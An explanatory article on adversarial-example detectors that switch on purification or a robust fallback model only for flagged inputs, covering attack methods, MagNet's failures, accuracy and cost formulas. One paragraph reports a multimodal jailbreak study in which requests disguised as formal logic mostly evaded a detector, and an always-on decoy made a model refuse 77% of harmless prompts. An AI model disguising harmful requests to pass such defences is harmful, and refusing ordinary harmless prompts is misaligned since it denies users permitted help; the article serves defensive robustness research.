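# Adversarial-input detectors that switch on a correction step only when it is needed

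## Adversarial inputs, defences and the idea of a gate

An adversarial input, more often called an adversarial example, is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. In a standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a layer of invisible noise is added. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks on learned classifiers back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by rewording it. A decade later, people were surprised by how little an attacker had to change to fool a deep neural network.

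The usual defences act on every input, and they tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which make up most of what a deployed model receives. A gate is a small detector that checks each input first, so that the defence acts only on suspicious ones. Two measurements show whether this works. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs, those nobody has tampered with, that a system classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and this figure means little without the name of the attack and the parts of the system it targeted.

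### Budgets and norms

The usual definition of an adversarial example sets a numerical limit on the size of the change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call an altered input x′ a valid adversarial example for a natural input x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class, so an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda.

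For images, four distances cover nearly all of the literature:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may touch every pixel but move none by more than ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. It stays low when many pixels each change slightly.
- L1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their sign. An attacker can spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly.
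- L0 is the number of pixels changed, by however much.

None of these norms matches human vision exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which uses three of them. The norms may not apply at all outside images. Someone disguising malware, for example, cares only that the program still does its damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend the norms on narrower grounds. They argue that a model that fails against small L-infinity noise will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions, although resisting that noise does not make a model safe in real use.

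The choice of norm matters for detectors because it affects the traces an attack leaves. Attacks that change the input in a similar way form an attack family. These families include small dense perturbations, sparse changes to a few pixels, visible patches, and word substitutions in text.

### The attacks

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, the number that measures how wrong its answer is. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. An untargeted attack is content with any wrong class; a targeted one aims at a particular class. The names that recur in work on detectors are these:

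- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε on every pixel at once: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in smaller steps and clips the result so that it stays within the budget.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is essentially the same loop, usually run from random starting points inside the budget.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image, steps towards the closest decision boundary, and repeats until it crosses.
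- Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. A confidence setting makes it push further past the boundary.
- SLIDE works within an L1 budget and at each step changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.
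- A patch attack overwrites one small region with whatever content works, with no limit on how far each pixel in it moves.

Attacks differ widely in strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, they got a lower attacked accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. In *Mind the box* (2021), a newer L1 attack beat the best of five SLIDE settings on 11 of 12 models. A high attacked accuracy against FGSM or SLIDE alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness. AutoAttack is strong against classifiers, but it contains nothing aimed at a detector or a gate.

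### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier completely, including its weights and gradients, but does not know the defence. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defenders have fully specified their defence, using that knowledge. An adaptive attacker facing a gated system designs the attack around the detector, the gate and the correction step together. Many papers call the adaptive setting "white-box".

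Papers use these labels inconsistently. In the paper on MagNet, an early defence described further on, a "blackbox" attacker knows the classifier but not the defence's parameters, which is roughly the grey-box case. Its "graybox" attacker also knows the defence, except for the trained parameters. Comparing two results therefore requires checking what each attacker knew or had access to.

Carlini and colleagues think the grey-box case is hardly worth testing. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design, so a defence that works only while its design is secret is not very convincing. Carlini and colleagues do allow a small secret, like an encryption key, provided the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. Their position is strict but hard to argue with when real attackers have an incentive to learn about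 the defence. Grey-box tests still have some use as a minimum check, because a detector that misses attacks designed without knowledge of it will not do better against informed ones.

### Two always-on defences

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

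In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights θ that keep even that worst loss low. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each training example, then updates the weights on the perturbed version with its correct label. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, but PGD restarts from many random points ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient methods would not find much higher ones. Against the strongest attacks tried, the paper's best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

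The protection from adversarial training is specific to the perturbation budget used in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a simple two-class problem in which no classifier can do better than a coin flip on average across L-infinity and L1 attacks, because the features that withstand one type of perturbation are vulnerable to the other. They acknowledge that this proof applies to a toy distribution. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several attack types at once usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained against each type alone.

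Purification cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Defense-GAN, for instance, uses a generative model trained on normal images. It searches for the image the model can produce that is closest to the suspect one, then passes that image to the classifier. This works only if the model can reproduce the panda but not the noise. The search is slow because every input needs many gradient steps, with several restarts. Other purifiers need only one pass through a network, but purifiers can also make matters worse. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked a purifier called APE-GAN by including it in their optimisation, and succeeded on every image. The attacked images' mean distance from the originals was 4.3 before purification and 5.8 after it.

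A purifier is a separate step, so a gate can skip it. But adversarial training changes the model's weights, so skipping it requires keeping a second model trained without it.

### The path through a gate

A gated system has a detector, which scores how likely an input is to be adversarial; a gate, which turns the score into a decision; and a corrector, which tries to recover the right answer for an attacked input. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, describe a plain version. Their corrector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. For each input x:

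1. The detector computes a score S(x), here from how much the classifier's prediction shifts when it sees the rebuilt image instead of x.
2. The gate compares S(x) with a threshold t.
3. If S(x) is at or below t, the classifier's answer on the untouched x stands.
4. If S(x) is above t, the system uses the classifier's answer on the rebuilt image.

The defender can set the threshold t without attacked examples, by choosing a false alarm rate (the share of clean inputs the detector flags) and finding the t that gives that rate on clean data. The defender cannot choose the detection rate (the share of attacked inputs flagged), because it depends on the attack.

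This gate is a hard switch that applies either full correction or none. A soft gate varies the strength of the correction with the detector's score, so an uncertain input gets a mild correction. With either gate, the detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm sends a clean input through the corrector, which may make the model's answer wrong. A missed attack goes to a model with no defence.

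Gating does not always save computation. In Vacanti and Van Looveren's design, computing the score requires rebuilding the image and running the classifier on the result, so the corrected answer already exists before the gate selects which answer to use. The gate can still help preserve accuracy in this design.

A system can correct a flagged input, reject it without giving an answer, or pass it to a more robust model, such as an adversarially trained one kept in reserve. Scores for these options are not comparable, though papers often treat them as if they were. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), for example, the detector filters out whatever it classes as adversarial, which requires an extra model query per input. The paper reports that attacks succeed less often with this detector than with adversarial training, at a fooling ratio of about 0.05 to 0.08. The two results are not equivalent,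 because the system with the detector answers only the inputs it lets through, while the adversarially trained model answers all of them.

Rejection suits a setting where a person can review the refused inputs. In a car that must read a road sign immediately, it may be little better than a wrong answer, and an attacker who only wants to stop the system working succeeds whenever an input is rejected. False alarms also do more harm under rejection, because the clean input gets no answer. Passing flagged inputs to a robust model instead means they still get an answer, but only with that model's accuracy.

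### MagNet and the claim about clean inputs

The idea of pairing a detector with a corrector goes back at least to *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017). Meng and Chen reasoned that normal images lie on or near a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that adversarial images lie off it. Autoencoders trained only on normal images approximate this surface. One or more detectors reject inputs that lie far from it, and a "reformer", also an autoencoder, moves the remaining inputs closer to it before they reach the classifier.

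MagNet has detectors and a correction step, called the reformer, but it uses them in the opposite way to a gated corrector. The reformer runs on every input that the detectors let through, as *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) confirms, and flagged inputs get no correction. Clean accuracy fell accordingly, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

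Meng and Chen count MagNet's decision on an attacked image as correct if the classifier gets the class right or a detector rejects the image. By that rule, MagNet scored 100% on CIFAR-10 against one setting of FGSM, well above its accuracy on clean images. This is most likely because the detectors rejected most of the attacked images.

Reforming every input was useful, though, because the reformer could repair faint attacks that the detectors missed. When Meng and Chen raised the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the perturbations grew, the detectors caught more of them and the reformer repaired fewer. At low confidence, the detectors caught fewer and the reformer repaired more. A gate that corrects only flagged inputs loses this protection unless its detector is sensitive enough to catch faint perturbations too.

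MagNet also failed against attackers who knew how it worked. Meng and Chen found that an attacker with the reformer's parameters could fool it every time. They proposed choosing at random among eight autoencoders, which brought the score back to about 80% when the attacker had to guess which one was in use. Carlini and Wagner then trained 32 autoencoders, built images that fooled all of them, and tried those images on a MagNet whose parameters they had not used. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. It needed larger perturbations than an attack on an undefended classifier (0.45 instead of 0.30 in L2 distance on CIFAR-10), but the increase does little to hinder an attacker.

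Later gated designs drop the always-on reformer and are said to leave clean inputs unaffected, which is a stronger claim than was made for MagNet. The claim is true of every clean input the detector does not flag, since the plain model handles it. For the system as a whole, it holds only if false alarms are very rare or the corrector does little harm to clean inputs.

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tests a defence for models that take both text and images. The defence attaches a decoy image to a prompt to help the model refuse harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. When the decoy was always attached, one model refused 77% of harmless prompts. Using a detector to decide when to attach it reduced this to 11%, the same as with no decoy. The detector flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts and nearly all of the requests disguised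 as code, but only 12 to 16% of those written in formal logic. The rest of the formal-logic requests reached the model without the decoy.

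## How clean and attacked accuracy add up in always-on and gated defences

How much clean accuracy a gate can preserve depends on how much the correction step harms clean inputs. If the harm is slight, there is little reason to withhold correction from any input, and the gate needlessly leaves attacks uncorrected when the detector misses them. If the harm is large, even a mediocre detector may preserve more accuracy on clean inputs than it loses on missed attacks.

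### The price of adversarial training

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 entry classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. An ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0%. RobustBench also lists an early adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% and 44.04%, so adversarial training has since improved on both measures.

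The leader is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network, but the comparison favours it because it is far larger and its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) cautions that RobustBench entries differ too much in architecture, training budget and synthetic data to isolate the effect of the training method, and that very large synthetic training sets can make robustness look better than it is. Developers now seem to gain robustness partly by using more computing, so they give up less clean accuracy.

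In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinary networks. For nearly every robust model, he looked up the figure for an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a related one if he found no figure. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The average gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes.

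The CIFAR-100 figure is probably too high. For the top CIFAR-100 model, Bunzel's gap implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure he gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. A closely related ordinary network gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Counting only exact architecture matches, the average gap is 14.0 points, but that average includes just ten models.

Comparing networks with the same architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training. In a gated defence, however, the model that handles unflagged inputs can have a different architecture from the one that handles flagged inputs. The fair comparison is therefore with the best ordinary model available, which widens the gap in clean accuracy.

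*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives ImageNet figures for Swin-L, one of the strongest models on the leaderboard, on a sample of 1,000 images. The table lists these figures alongside those for the top models on the two CIFAR leaderboards. The CIFAR-100 figures also come from RobustBench.

| Data set and L-infinity budget | Leading robust model, clean | Same model, AutoAttack | Ordinary model, similar architecture | Best ordinary model |
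|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 80.75% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 83.12% | 91.00% |

The ordinary figures are Bunzel's, except for the 94.78%. The 83.12% is the median of his matched ImageNet networks. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so "leading" here means best among the models developers submitted to it.

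AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained networks, reached 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would have put it first. A stronger attack that replaced the add-on's unhelpful gradients with an approximation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

### The price of diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier first adds enough random noise to the image to mask the attacker's perturbation. A diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, then removes the noise in steps, and the result goes to the classifier.

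Clean accuracy falls because the noise also obscures real detail. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure as purification error, in which the rebuilt image ends up in a different class from the original. More noise removes more of the attack but makes this error more likely, so the designer has to compromise.

The loss of clean accuracy varies a lot between data sets. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 92.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.2% on CIFAR-100 for DiffPure, a 2022 purifier that later work uses as its baseline. Bunzel's ordinary network of the same architecture gets about 81% on CIFAR-100. The best purifier in *AMRM-Pure* reaches 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.9% on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 figure is still about 11 points below that of Bunzel's network.

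Attacked accuracy is harder to measure because the purifier's randomness and many steps interfere with gradient attacks. Dou and colleagues note that AutoAttack therefore tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. As a stronger test, they ran 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier at each step. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, their best purifier scored 75.8% under AutoAttack, which would put it ahead of the RobustBench leader, but only 62.1% under the stronger attack, which puts it well behind. DiffPure scored 42.2% under the stronger attack.

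Nguyen and colleagues claim that their 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack is a record among both purification and adversarial training methods. The claim does not hold for adversarial training, since an adversarially trained Swin-L reaches 62.3% at the same budget. Part of that difference probably comes from the classifier used with the purifier, which was an older and weaker network.

Purification also adds running time. Nguyen and colleagues timed three methods on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image, a later method that purifies each image eight times took 46.98, and their own took 1.08. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds for a purifier that compresses the many denoising steps into very few. Dou and colleagues used a slower processor and batches of 32 images, and DiffPure took 81.54 seconds on ImageNet, or about 2.5 seconds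 per image if that is the time for a whole batch. Their most robust purifier was more accurate than DiffPure and also faster on ImageNet, at 62.52 seconds, but it was slower on CIFAR-10, at 29.73 seconds against 12.39.

### The accuracy of a gated system

Suppose that the detector's errors have nothing to do with the classifier's. Six numbers then settle the accuracy of a system with a hard switch:

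- q is the false alarm rate, and t is the detection rate (not the detector's threshold).
- a0 is clean accuracy without correction, and ac is clean accuracy when the system corrects every input.
- r0 and rc are the same two accuracies under a particular attack.

Clean inputs split into two streams. A share 1 − q goes to the unmodified model, which gets a0 of them right. The remaining share q goes through the corrector, and the system gets ac of those right. Adding the streams gives

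clean accuracy = (1 − q)·a0 + q·ac = a0 − q(a0 − ac).

Attacked inputs split in the same way, with t in place of q:

attacked accuracy = (1 − t)·r0 + t·rc = r0 + t(rc − r0).

The system therefore loses a fraction q of the clean accuracy that always-on correction would lose, and gains a fraction t of the protection that always-on correction would provide.

In an invented example, the unmodified model gets 93% of clean inputs right, and correction lowers that to 84%. Under attack, the unmodified model gets 0% right and the corrected one 50%. The detector flags 5% of clean inputs and 90% of attacked ones. With the gate, clean accuracy is 0.93 − 0.05 × 0.09, or 92.55%, and attacked accuracy is 0.9 × 0.50, or 45%. Compared with correcting everything, the gate gains 8.55 points on clean inputs and loses 5 points under attack.

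All three attack figures, t, r0 and rc, must come from the same attack. If the detection rate comes from a paper on detectors and the corrected accuracy from a paper on purifiers, their product doesn't correspond to any attack that was tested. The detection rate also falls, often steeply, when attackers design their attacks to evade the detector.

### When suspicious inputs are also hard inputs

The assumption of independence is convenient but often false, because clean inputs that are hard to classify set off many detectors more often than easy ones do. These detectors respond when the classifier is unsure of its answer or when the input looks unusual, and a dark or oddly framed photograph can meet both conditions without any tampering.

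The formula still holds if a0 and ac inside the brackets refer to flagged clean inputs only, but the loss can be larger or smaller. The unmodified model already gets many hard inputs wrong, so correction has fewer right answers to spoil. But hard inputs often lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change from the corrector can make a right answer wrong.

In the example, suppose the unmodified model gets 60% of the flagged clean inputs right and the corrector lowers this to 40%. The loss is then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percentage point instead of 0.45. If the corrector lowers it only to 55%, the loss is 0.25 points. In the worst case, the corrector turns a correct answer into a wrong one on every flagged input, and the loss is 5 points. The clean loss therefore cannot exceed the false alarm rate, whatever the dependence.

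The same problem affects attacked inputs, where it matters more. As with MagNet, the attacks that the detector misses can be the ones the corrector would repair best. Suppose half the attacks in the example are strong, and the detector catches all of them but the corrector repairs only 20%. The other half are faint; the detector catches 80%, and the corrector would repair 80% if it ran on all of them. The averages are still a 90% detection rate and 50% accuracy after correction, so the formula still gives 45%. The actual accuracy is 42%, because the detector misses only faint attacks, which the corrector repairs well.

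Measuring the whole system on the same inputs solves this problem. The formula is then useful as a check, because a large difference between the accuracy it predicts and the measured accuracy means that detection and correction succeed on different inputs.

### Accuracy with the flagged inputs left out

If a system rejects flagged inputs, the same dependence can raise its measured accuracy even though the classifier is no better. This happens when the detector flags hard inputs and the evaluation drops them, so accuracy is measured only on the easier inputs that remain.

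Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) show the size of this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. They tested classifiers that label Android apps as benign or malicious on the MalScan collection of 23,196 apps. Five of the defences included a detector for adversarial inputs, with a threshold that flagged the top 5% of validation examples. In deferred mode, the system sets flagged apps aside for further analysis and excludes them when calculating accuracy. In conservative mode, it labels them malicious and includes them.

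An ordinary network with no detector classified 97.38% of unattacked apps correctly. The best detector-equipped model, DNN+, reached 98.12% in deferred mode, after excluding 4.98% of the apps. It therefore classified 93.2% of all the apps correctly (98.12% of the remaining 95.02%). The table repeats this calculation for each detector.

| Detector | Accuracy, deferred mode | Apps excluded | Correct answers as a share of all apps | Accuracy, conservative mode |
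|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.38% | 0% | 97.4% | 97.38% |
| DNN+ (extra outlier class) | 98.12% | 4.98% | 93.2% | 96.19% |
| DLA (activations in all dense layers) | 97.91% | 5.54% | 92.5% | 97.18% |
| KDE (activations in one late layer) | 97.29% | 3.71% | 93.7% | 96.19% |
| ICNN (separate network on the app's features) | 97.37% | 5.11% | 92.4% | 93.73% |
| PAD-SMA (adversarially trained classifier and detector) | 95.62% | 4.56% | 91.3% | 94.43% |

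When every app had to get a label, none of the five matched the ordinary network's accuracy. DNN+, which had ranked first, dropped to 96.19% because in conservative mode it labelled 6.22% of benign apps malicious, about twice the ordinary network's 3.13%. An app store using it this way would block legitimate developers' software.

Excluding 5% of inputs can greatly inflate accuracy. The ordinary network was wrong on only 2.62% of apps, so a detector that flagged exactly those apps could raise accuracy to 100% and still exclude fewer apps than DNN+ did. A detector that flagged apps at random would not change accuracy.

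Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe the excluded apps as challenging and say that leaving them out boosts accuracy. Their figures support this for DNN+ and DLA, but excluding apps did not improve accuracy for KDE or ICNN. KDE's classifier appears to be the ordinary network, since the two miss the same 2.13% of malicious apps. If so, the ordinary network must have been right about nearly every app KDE excluded. The share of false alarms that occur on hard inputs seems to depend on the detector, so it needs to be measured for each one.

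The counting rule matters even more under attack. In a grey-box attack, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also altered malicious apps to fool the classifier while ignoring the detector. PAD-SMA's detector flagged 96.68% of them, so the attack succeeded 3.32% of the time in conservative mode. The success rate was 100% in deferred mode, which left out the flagged apps, because every remaining app had fooled the classifier. Since the same system can look almost perfect or useless under the same attack, a fair report gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which add up to 100%.

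### How many attacks would justify correcting everything

Clean and attacked accuracy pull in opposite directions, so a choice between gating and always-on correction needs an estimate of how common attacks are. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacked. Weighting the two accuracies by 1 − p and p, and subtracting the always-on average from the gated one, leaves a short condition. Gating has the higher average accuracy when

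(1 − p)(1 − q)(a0 − ac) > p(1 − t)(rc − r0).

The left side is the clean accuracy that the gate preserves by leaving unflagged inputs alone. The right side is the protection it loses on attacks that the detector misses. In the invented example, the two sides are equal when attacks make up about 63% of inputs. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 20%, they are equal at about 18%.

An 18% break-even sounds like good news for weak detectors, but most of it has nothing to do with detection. Set t to zero, so that the detector catches no attacks at all, and the gate still beats always-on correction until attacks reach about 15% of inputs. It wins because the unmodified model is better on clean inputs. A gated system therefore also has to beat the unmodified model with no defence, which it does when

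p·t(rc − r0) > (1 − p)·q(a0 − ac).

Together, the two conditions give the range of attack shares in which the gate is the best of the three options. In terms of the odds p/(1 − p), the range runs from D·q/t to D·(1 − q)/(1 − t), where D is the clean loss from full correction divided by its gain under attack, (a0 − ac)/(rc − r0). The range exists whenever t is greater than q, so the detector only has to flag attacked inputs more often than clean ones, and the width of the range depends on how much more often it does so.

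The next table applies this to the published figures for always-on defences, assuming a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs. Each row pairs an ordinary model with a leading robust model as the corrector. The calculation assumes that attacks reduce the ordinary model's accuracy to 0% and the robust model's to its AutoAttack accuracy. The results are calculated from separate measurements rather than from tests of working systems.

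| Ordinary model and corrector | Gate is best if it detects 90% of attacks | Gate is best if it detects 20% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% to 63% attacked | 4% to 18% attacked |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet (94.78%) and leader | 0.1% to 12% | 0.4% to 2% |
| CIFAR-10, best ordinary model (99.50%) and leader | 0.4% to 43% | 2% to 9% |
| CIFAR-100, best ordinary model (96.08%) and leader | 3% to 82% | 11% to 37% |
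| ImageNet, best ordinary model (91.00%) and Swin-L | 1% to 63% | 4% to 18% |

A gate helps less when the always-on defence loses little clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 rows, correcting every input lowers clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, so with a detector that catches 20% of attacks, correcting everything is better once attacks exceed about 2% of inputs. On CIFAR-100, full correction lowers clean accuracy by nearly 21 points, and gating with the same weak detector remains worthwhile until attacks reach 37% of inputs.

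The 20% is a fair figure for a weak detector. The five malware detectors all had thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean apps, and three of them caught fewer than one in ten of the grey-box attacks (ICNN 2.09%, DLA 5.83% and KDE 8.25%). DNN+ caught 38.63%. ICNN flagged attacked apps less often than clean ones, so by the rule above, a system with that detector would do better without a gate.

### One attack in a thousand inputs

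Most deployed classifiers probably face attack rates far below any of these break-even points. If one in every thousand inputs is attacked, then out of a million inputs, the example's better detector flags 900 of the 1,000 attacked ones and 49,950 (5%) of the 999,000 clean ones. Only about 1.8% of the flagged inputs are attacked.

With rejection, this means that a person reviewing the flagged inputs sees about 55 harmless ones for every attack. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the flagged inputs to be real attacks. A detector with a threshold that strict will usually catch fewer attacks, so detection rates measured at a 5% false alarm rate are of little use for judging such a system.

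Most of the flagged clean inputs still get the right answer after correction, but correcting all 49,950 of them loses about 4,500 right answers, while correcting the 900 attacked inputs gains 450. At this attack rate, the unmodified model has the highest average accuracy, at 92.91%, compared with 92.50% for the gated system and 83.97% for always-on correction.

That result mostly shows that average accuracy is a weak goal, because it counts a misread holiday photograph and a successful fraud equally. If a wrong answer on an attacked input does k times as much harm as a wrong answer on a clean one, k multiplies the side that contains p in both conditions above. At one attack per thousand inputs, the example's gate is worth having when k is above about 10, and always-on correction is better only when k exceeds about 1,700. With the 20% detector, the two thresholds are about 45 and 210.

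I trust this kind of reasoning more than any single estimate of p, because attackers choose how often to attack. A system that receives one attack per thousand inputs today may receive many more once someone finds an attack that works.

### Running time

Gating can also save computation. If the detector costs Cd per input and the corrector Cc, and running the classifier costs the same either way, the expected extra cost per input is

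Cd + [(1 − p)q + p·t]·Cc.

The term in square brackets is the share of inputs that the detector flags. In the example, it is 5.1% at one attack per thousand inputs. DiffPure's time per ImageNet image then falls from 4.13 seconds to an average of 0.21 seconds, and that of Nguyen and colleagues' purifier falls from 1.08 seconds to about 0.05 seconds, plus the detector's running time in each case. Gating saves time as long as the detector takes less than about 95% as long as the corrector, which is easy to achieve when the corrector is a diffusion model. Designs such as Vacanti and Van Looveren's lose this saving because they run the corrector on every input.

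A flagged image still takes much longer than the average, more than four seconds with DiffPure, which is too long for a car that has to recognise a road sign. The average also depends on how many inputs are attacks. If every input were an attack, the detector would flag 90% of them and the average would rise to 3.7 seconds. Someone could slow the service down by sending inputs that set off the detector, even if those inputs didn't fool the classifier.

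When the corrector is a second, adversarially trained network, gating it saves little time, because the network needs only one ordinary pass per image. A detector of similar size could cancel that saving altogether. A gate in front of such a corrector is therefore worth adding only for the clean accuracy it preserves.

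## What lightweight detectors measure

Most lightweight detectors run quickly because they use numbers the classifier already computes. Each layer of a classifier turns the image into a new set of numbers, called activations or features, and the last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Detectors differ in which of these numbers they use and in whether building them requires examples of attacks.

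### A small network inside the classifier

The most direct method is to train a second, much smaller network to tell attacked inputs from clean ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), this network branches off one of the classifier's hidden layers and outputs the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. The researchers first train the classifier as usual, then attack every training image to get equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Finally, they freeze the classifier's weights and train only the branch.

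The branch adds little running time because the classifier has already computed the branch's input. A detector that takes the logits as input can be even smaller, since a ten-class problem has only ten logits. DAD, a system with a soft gate described later, uses a logit detector.

The output is a true probability only when half the inputs are attacks. In that case, a well-calibrated branch's output of 0.9 means a 90% probability of an attack. If only one input in a thousand is an attack, the same output means a probability of about 0.9%. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning for a gate.

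A branch's performance also depends on the attacks in its training set. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the best layer for the branch changes with the attack, and that precision varies with the attack's settings, so a designer may need several detectors. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) puts a detector on every hidden layer and combines their outputs. Its detection accuracy, averaged over four attacks, was 92.74% on one data set and 90.53% on another. These figures are hard to use because they combine false alarms with missed attacks. If half the test images were clean, an accuracy of 92.74% could mean a false alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 14.5%.

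### The class token in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others, so by the last layer the class token summarises the whole image. The classifier bases its answer on this token, so the token is an obvious place to look for signs of an attack.

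*Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single linear layer on the class token to distinguish clean from attacked ImageNet images. The token has 768 values in ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, so the detector adds almost no computation. Maps of the classifier's attention suggest why the detector might work. On a clean picture of an eagle, attention fell on the head and beak, while one mapping method showed it moving towards the edges on attacked images.

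Wu and colleagues report only AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. Protego's AUC ranged from 92.45% to 100% across six attacks and three transformers. They write in the abstract that every AUC is above 95%, but the results table lists 92.45% for BIM and 93.11% for a patch attack, both on the same transformer.

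Wu and colleagues also claim that Protego withstands adaptive attacks and attacks missing from its training data, but they report no test of either. They describe training features made by subtracting the features of a clean image from those of its attacked version, but a gate in use could not compute these because it receives only one version of each image.

*ViTGuard* (2024) hides random patches of the image, fills them in with an autoencoder, and compares the attention maps and class tokens of the original and rebuilt images. This takes more computation than one linear layer because the system has to rebuild the image and run the transformer on it again.

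### Distances between features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, describe each class by where its training images fall in feature space. They compute the mean feature vector μc of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary together. An input with features f(x) gets the score

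M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μc).

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign so that a low score means an unusual input. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. An image of a panda altered to be classified as a gibbon can cross into the gibbon region and still lie far from any real gibbon image.

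The means and covariance come from clean images, but Lee and colleagues take a weighted sum of the scores from several layers and fit the weights on both clean and attacked images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses a version of the Mahalanobis detector fitted on clean data as a baseline.

Calculating the distances takes little computation, but the full method also changes the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separates clean and abnormal images better. This step requires a gradient calculation and another pass through the network for each layer used.

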